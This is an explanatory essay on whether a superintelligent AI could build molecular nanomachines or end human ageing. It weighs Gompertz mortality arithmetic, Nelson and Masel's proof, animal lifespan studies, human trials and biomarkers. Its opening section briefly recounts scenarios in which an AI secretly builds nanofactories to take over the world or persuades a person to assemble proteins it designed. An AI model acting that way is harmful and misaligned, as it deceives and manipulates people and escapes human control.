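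Cells make fewer errors than any of these devices. Using proofreading and repair, they copy DNA with about one mistake per billion letters. That error rate is low enough for Drexler's smallest assembler, but it is a million times higher than he expects of mature systems, and it applies only to DNA.

### Why some writers expect an ASI to succeed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that secretly builds nanofactories and uses them to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expect a superintelligence to master such technology. They reason that evolution produced self-copying molecular machines without foresight, so a mind that can plan should do much better. They think progress has been slow because the design problem is hard for humans.

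Yudkowsky sketched a possible route to molecular nanotechnology in 2008. An AI works out how proteins fold, orders DNA by mail, and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins. These form a crude machine that builds a better one. AlphaFold has since made the first step look much more realistic, though it needed a large database of protein structures measured in laboratories.

Sceptics answer that an ASI would still have to test its designs. The National Research Council pointed out that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. An early machine might also have problems that its designer had not thought to simulate, such as a part sticking in a particular place. Tests take time, and Amodei lists the slowness of the outside world among the factors limiting a very intelligent AI. Nobody knows how many tests a nanofactory would need one after another.

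Baker's results give some support to both sides. Better software made each protein design about a hundred times more likely to work, which saved much laboratory testing. But four in five designs still failed, and sticking to a target is a much simpler job than building a machine.

Another difficulty with Drexler's preferred route is the change from soft machines in water to hard ones in a vacuum. Jones does not see how anyone could make this change, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible conditions. His doubt is a good reason not to assume that success would be quick, but an ASI might find a way or avoid the change altogether, for example by starting with microscope tips.

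### Which claims are settled

Known physics rules out the most extreme versions of the idea. A machine that only moves atoms could not turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions do not change an atom's nucleus. It also could not make every arrangement of atoms, since some would fall apart immediately. An arm at room temperature could not have an error rate of exactly zero, though the rate might be low enough not to matter. Genewein and colleagues accordingly list arbitrarily reshaping matter with nanobots among the feats that an ASI is not certain to achieve.

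Other claims already have working examples. Cells contain programmable machines that build complex molecules, and cells copy themselves within minutes. People can design working proteins, make DNA motors turn, and place single atoms where they want them.

Whether a nanofactory is possible is still unknown. Nobody has shown that there are enough reliable reactions to build one, that its parts would not jam, or that it could make a kilogram of anything in an hour. No known limit rules it out, but it could still be impossible, just as trisecting an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge was impossible before anyone had proved it.

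Whether diamond machines can be built may matter less for medicine than it seems from the debate over them. People have imagined tiny robots that patrol the blood and destroy infections, but white blood cells already do this. An ASI that could redesign those cells might achieve much of what people wanted from the robots without building a nanofactory.

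## Ending ageing as a test of the argument

Ageing is a harder test for the argument than nanotechnology, because two biologists claim to have proved that nobody can stop it. If they are right, we already know of one thing that no ASI could do. But "ending ageing" has several meanings, and their proof applies to only some of them.

### Four meanings of "ending ageing"

A doctor might cure the diseases that come with age, such as cancer and dementia. She might slow ageing, so that her patients were as healthy at 70 as people now are at 50. She might reverse it, so that a 70-year-old became as healthy as he had been at 40. Or she might keep each patient's yearly risk of death constant as they aged.

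The fourth meaning is the easiest to measure, because it requires only a record of who died and when. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines ageing as a rise in the risk of death with age. Slowing or reversing ageing is harder to define, because specialists disagree about what ageing is. For *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging*, Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked researchers what causes ageing, when it begins and what would count as rejuvenation, and no answer to any question won a majority.

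### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying grows exponentially with age. In rich countries today it doubles roughly every eight years, so the yearly risk at age x is about

h(x) = h₀ × 2^((x − 30)/8)

Here h₀ is the risk at age 30. In Switzerland it is about 0.04% a year, according to the figures Efimov and colleagues use. By age 70 the risk has doubled five times, to about 1.3%.

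The table shows the age that half of a group of Swiss 30-year-olds would reach under different hypothetical treatments, according to this formula.

| Treatment | Age that half would reach |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Halve the risk of death at every age | 96 |
| Reset the risk once, at 60, to that of a 30-year-old | 117 |
| Halve the speed of ageing, so that the risk doubles every 16 years | 130 |
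| Reset the risk every 30 years | 406 |
| Hold the risk at that of a 30-year-old | 1,789 |

Halving the risk of death at every age adds only eight years of life, because the risk doubles every eight years. Curing a single disease adds even less. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, and if a cure cut the risk of death by a quarter at every age, people would gain 8 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 3.3 years. Slowing ageing would add many more years, and repeated rejuvenation would add more still.

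Suppose a treatment held everyone's risk at a round 0.1% a year. The share of people still alive after t years would be

S(t) = e^(−0.001t)

The average remaining life would be 1/0.001 = 1,000 years. Half the people would die within (ln 2)/0.001 ≈ 693 years, and the average is higher because a few would live for a very long time. After 5,000 years fewer than one in a hundred would be left. Even without ageing, people would still die from accidents, infections and murder.

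A constant risk of death is also no help if it is high. The Gompertz curve flattens in extreme old age, and the risk seems to level off at around 50% a year after age 100. Efimov and colleagues calculate that people whose risk stayed at that of a 110-year-old would live a median of one more year.

### What AI leaders have claimed

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years within five to ten years of becoming as capable as he imagined. He argued that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. This argument is weak because much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. His better evidence was that some drugs lengthen the lives of rodents and that some turtles live for up to 200 years.

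He said again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that AI might, in five to ten years, make it possible to double the human lifespan. Even if a treatment existed by then, a 60-year-old who took it would need another 90 years to reach 150.

Amodei also mentioned "escape velocity", the idea that people can stay ahead of ageing without a complete cure if new treatments add more than one year to their remaining lives each year. De Grey (2004) had used this idea in *Escape Velocity* to argue that lifespans could become unlimited. Amodei warned that escape velocity might be biologically impossible.

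Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within the next decade or so. This would include ageing only if ageing counts as a disease. Genewein and colleagues, who are researchers at his company, are more cautious and say that even an ASI might not be able to cure ageing.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk called ageing a very solvable problem, without giving a date or saying which of the four meanings he had in mind. He reasoned that because all parts of the body age at about the same rate, there must be a simple common cause. But evolution would produce the same pattern without a common cause, because natural selection only weakly favours a heart that outlasts the lungs.

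### Nelson and Masel's double bind

The biologists Nelson and Masel (2017) claim to have proved that ageing is unavoidable in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*. According to earlier theories, animals age because natural selection acts only weakly against harm that comes late in life. This left open the possibility that a body with better genes would not age. Nelson and Masel argue that every multicellular body would age even if selection were perfect.

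In their argument, each cell has two qualities. Vigour is how well the cell works, and cooperation is how much of its effort it spends on the body instead of on itself. Mutations and other damage reduce one or the other.

In one of Nelson and Masel's simulations, one healthy cell in 1,000 loses its vigour at each step. If cells do not compete with one another, nothing removes the sluggish ones, and 37% of cells are still healthy after 1,000 steps and 5% after 3,000.

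Now suppose healthy cells can crowd out sluggish ones. If loss of vigour were the only problem, the body could keep a stable population of healthy cells forever. But some cells stop cooperating. They multiply faster because they don't spend resources on the body as other cells do, and they take over, as cancer cells do. Nelson and Masel made this kind of damage a hundred times rarer in their simulations, but it still destroyed the body eventually.

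The general version of the argument splits the change in each quality into two parts:

change in the average = effect of competition + effect of new damage

New damage harms both the vigour of cells and their cooperation. Competition between cells helps vigour but harms cooperation, so cells lose vigour if they do not compete and cooperate less if they do. A body can slow its decline by changing how much its cells compete, but it cannot stop it.

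The proof needs several assumptions. One is that damage never stops completely, which is reasonable because the machinery that repairs cells can itself be damaged. Another is that sluggish cells and uncooperative cells are mostly different cells. If they were the same cells, competition could remove both problems at once.

Nelson and Masel describe a partial example in the thymus, an organ that trains immune cells and receives fresh cells from the bone marrow. The fresh cells outcompete older ones, which are weaker and more likely to become cancerous. This only delays ageing, because the stem cells in the marrow also wear out. The argument therefore depends on no undamaged cells arriving from outside the body.

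### Replies about repair from outside

Fight Aging!'s *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition* quotes the researchers as saying that stopping ageing "can't be done by natural selection or by anything else". That claim goes further than their model. Unlike competition between cells, a doctor could grow cells in a laboratory, test them for both kinds of damage, discard the faulty ones and give the rest to her patient. The model does not show that this would fail.

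A reader made a similar point under *In the press this week* (Mitteldorf, 2017), a hostile reply to the proof. They argued that a body could go on ageing while doctors kept undoing the effects, and that the model applies equally to a life of 500 years and one of 50. Mitteldorf objected that the proof does not establish how long the decline must take. Nelson and Masel agree that their model shows only that decline is inevitable, not how large it is, and they allow that some bodies might age at a negligible rate.

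Mitteldorf also claimed that mathematical models can never prove anything impossible. This is wrong, because a proof can rule out an outcome in every case that meets the proof's assumptions. The question is whether a patient treated by an ASI would meet them.

The second law of thermodynamics allows a body to stay in good order as long as its surroundings become more disordered, so repair requires energy but the law doesn't forbid it. Some people still use physics to support the proof. *Forget about major life extension* (Bownds, 2018) quotes a commentary that traces damage in cells to this law.

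### Species that hardly age

Several species seem to age very slowly or not at all. The best-studied is the hydra, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long. Researchers have watched hydras for more than four years without seeing deaths increase or reproduction decline, according to *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra*. In that time some of a hydra's cells would have divided about 300 times.

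Even among hydras, ageing depends on the species and the conditions. *Conditional Senescence and Longevity Mechanisms in Early-Branching Metazoans*, a review from September 2026, describes one species that hardly ages and another that declines rapidly in the cold.

The naked mole rat is more relevant to people because it is a mammal. In 2018 researchers at Calico, a company that Google founded to study ageing, examined records of more than 3,000 of these animals. The risk of death stayed at about one in 10,000 a day, or 3.6% a year, instead of rising with age. But few of the animals were very old, so the researchers could have missed a rise late in life.

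*Horizons in the evolution of aging* reports that turtles seemed not to age until a longer study found that their survival and reproduction decline with age. Mitteldorf's most extreme example is Pando, a colony of genetically identical aspens in Utah, which he says is 80,000 years old. Other estimates are as low as 16,000 years, and each trunk lives little more than a century.

These species do not refute Nelson and Masel, because their bodies may be declining too slowly to measure. But they show that the double bind need not cause noticeable ageing over the periods researchers have observed. *The Evolution of the Hallmarks of Aging* suggests that animals without obvious ageing succeed mostly by replacing damaged cells rather than slowing the damage. People could not easily copy this, because most neurons in the human brain have to last a lifetime.

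### Mutations in the brain and heart

Efimov and colleagues calculated how long people could live if medicine eliminated every cause of ageing except mutations in the body's cells. They chose mutations because these destroy information, which makes them especially hard to reverse. In their model a fixed share μ of the neurons dies each year, and the brain fails when too few are left. If the brain starts with X₀ neurons and needs at least X_c, it lasts for

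t = (1/μ) × ln(X₀/X_c)

The heart has the same problem, since its muscle cells rarely divide. The liver could work for thousands of years because it replaces its cells. Taking the organs together gives a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years, compared with 1,789 years for people whose risk of death stayed at the level of a 30-year-old.

This would leave room for Amodei's 150 years, but it would rule out a constant low risk for many centuries. The study's title calls the result an "upper bound", but it is one only for treatments that leave the mutations in place. Efimov and colleagues deliberately exclude large-scale cell replacement. They also mention editing the DNA of whole tissues, which they consider extremely far from use in patients.

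*Replacement‐Based Ageing Interventions for Systemic Rejuvenation* (Olaisen, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) reviews treatments that replace parts of the body. Replacing neurons carries a risk that replacing a heart does not, because the patient might lose the memories that the old neurons held. Nobody knows whether replacing them gradually would prevent this.

### Olshansky's demographic case

In 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues used death records instead of a theory of cells. They examined some of the world's longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019 and found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes their conclusion that probably no more than 15% of women and 5% of men will survive to 100. They consider radical life extension implausible this century.

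The Gompertz law helps explain the slowdown. Once few people die young, most further gains must come from reducing the risk of death in old age, and each halving of that risk adds only about eight years. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) also reports that the maximum lifespan did not rise during the period, though the average did.

But nobody in these populations had received a treatment known to slow human ageing. The data are good evidence that treating one disease after another will not double lifespan, but they cannot show how long people would live with a treatment that nobody has tried.

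Olshansky and his colleagues say their conclusion applies "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", a condition that an ASI could meet by slowing ageing that much. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues similarly about the record human lifespan of 122 years, which some demographers treat as a natural limit. He says that animals have no fixed limit, because several treatments have extended their maximum lifespan, and that nobody has yet applied such treatments to people.

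### Treatments in animals

Researchers have lengthened the lives of animals in many ways. The table gives some of the best-known results.

| Treatment | Animal | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing one gene | Worm | Lifespan nearly doubled |
| Rapamycin, an immune-suppressing drug, from 20 months | Mouse | Age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males |
| Antibody against the inflammatory protein IL-11, from 75 weeks | Mouse | Median lifespan rose by 25% in females and 22.5% in males |
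| Rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib | Mouse | Median lifespan rose by about 30% |
| Three reprogramming genes, from 124 weeks | Mouse | Median remaining life rose by 109% |

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* says the worm result launched the field. The effect in worms is the largest, but effects usually shrink in longer-lived animals. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that only delayed tumours could lengthen their lives without slowing the rest of ageing.

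The last result is much less impressive than it sounds, because the mice were already very old when they were treated. The treatment raised their median remaining life from about 9 weeks to 18.5, which made their lives only about 7% longer measured from birth.

That treatment used partial reprogramming, which is the most direct attempt to reverse ageing. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic cell. A cell that goes all the way back loses its original type and may form a tumour. Researchers therefore switch on some of the genes for a short time, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. A cancer biologist who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that anyone could do this safely in all of a person's cells.

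AI has already contributed to this work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain reprogramming markers as the originals. The figure comes from the companies themselves and measures how well cells reprogram, not lifespan.

### Trials in people

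Human trials are at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 US regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Doctors inject a virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye of people with damaged optic nerves. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so the doctors can switch them off. This phase 1 trial mainly tests safety. Success would show that the method can help an eye, which is far from showing that it can rejuvenate a person.

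Rapamycin has gone further, to a trial in healthy people called PEARL. Participants aged 50 to 85 took one of two low weekly doses or a placebo for 48 weeks, and 114 completed the trial. The researchers reported in 2025 that the drug had not significantly changed their main measure, the amount of fat around the organs. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial was much too short and too small to show whether rapamycin extends life.

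### How long a trial of ageing takes

Suppose an ASI designs a drug that halves the speed of ageing, and it works the first time. Doctors give the drug to one group of 70-year-olds and a placebo to a similar group. The table uses the Gompertz formula to show how many people the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths by the usual statistical standard.

| Length of trial | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with drug | People needed in each group |
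|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.6% | 6.8% | 16,800 |
| 10 years | 18.2% | 14.6% | 1,700 |
| 20 years | 49% | 33% | 140 |

A drug that slows ageing makes little difference to the risk of death at first, because it only slows the rise in that risk. A larger trial could detect the difference sooner, but even one with 34,000 people would take five years. A trial with younger volunteers would take longer, because so few of them die.

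Researchers can save time by counting new diseases instead of deaths. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would do this with 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and would still take about six years.

These delays matter most if the first design is imperfect. Suppose each new version of a treatment adds ten years to people's lives but takes 20 years to develop and test. Patients would age faster than the treatment improved, so they would never reach de Grey's escape velocity. An ASI could test many versions at once, but unless it could simulate human bodies accurately, it would have to wait for the results of each round of trials before designing the next versions.

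A trial could show within a decade or two that people's risk had stopped rising, but not that it would stay flat for centuries. If Efimov and colleagues are right about neurons, patients could appear not to age until well past 100.

A treatment could still work before anyone had proved it, and some people would take it without waiting.

### Whether biomarkers could shorten the trials

A biomarker is something doctors can measure now that predicts a patient's later health. The best-known biomarkers of ageing are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA. If a clock reliably showed after six months whether a drug had slowed ageing, an ASI could try 40 versions one after another in the time that a 20-year trial takes. Amodei guessed that reliable biomarkers might be what ageing research needs most.

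The clocks do not yet give consistent results. In a US trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either cut their calories for two years or ate as usual. One clock indicated that the diet had slowed ageing by 2 to 3%, while two others showed no significant effect.

A measurement can also predict death in untreated people and still mislead doctors about a treatment. In the late 1980s American researchers tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

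Researchers can only tell whether an ageing clock is reliable by comparing its readings with how long treated people live. That requires at least one long trial, and possibly a new one for each very different kind of treatment. An ASI might shorten the process by studying stored blood from old trials or by finding a marker that causes ageing instead of accompanying it. We cannot say in advance how much time this would save.

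### Which of the four claims are settled

No proven limit rules out any of the four claims. If its assumptions hold, Nelson and Masel's proof rules out a multicellular body that avoids decline without outside help. Arithmetic also rules out living forever with a constant risk of death, since any constant risk above zero eventually kills everyone.

Doctors have demonstrated part of the first claim. Surgeons cure cataracts, a common disease of old age, by replacing the lens of the eye, and they cure many cancers caught early. Nobody has shown that every disease of old age has a cure.

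Researchers have lengthened the lives of worms and mice, which is good evidence that ageing can be slowed in some animals. They have not established whether any treatment slows ageing in people, but the animal results make this the most likely of the three remaining claims to be true.

Reversing ageing has a natural precedent. A woman's egg cells are as old as she is, yet her baby starts life young. An old cell can therefore give rise to a young body, but this makes a new person instead of rejuvenating an existing one. Cellular reprogramming has reversed some signs of age in cells and in mice, but whether it could do so throughout a living person is unknown.

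The claim that an ASI could keep a person's risk of death low for centuries is also undecided, and it has the least evidence. The hydra comes closest to a working example, but it has no brain whose memories it must preserve.
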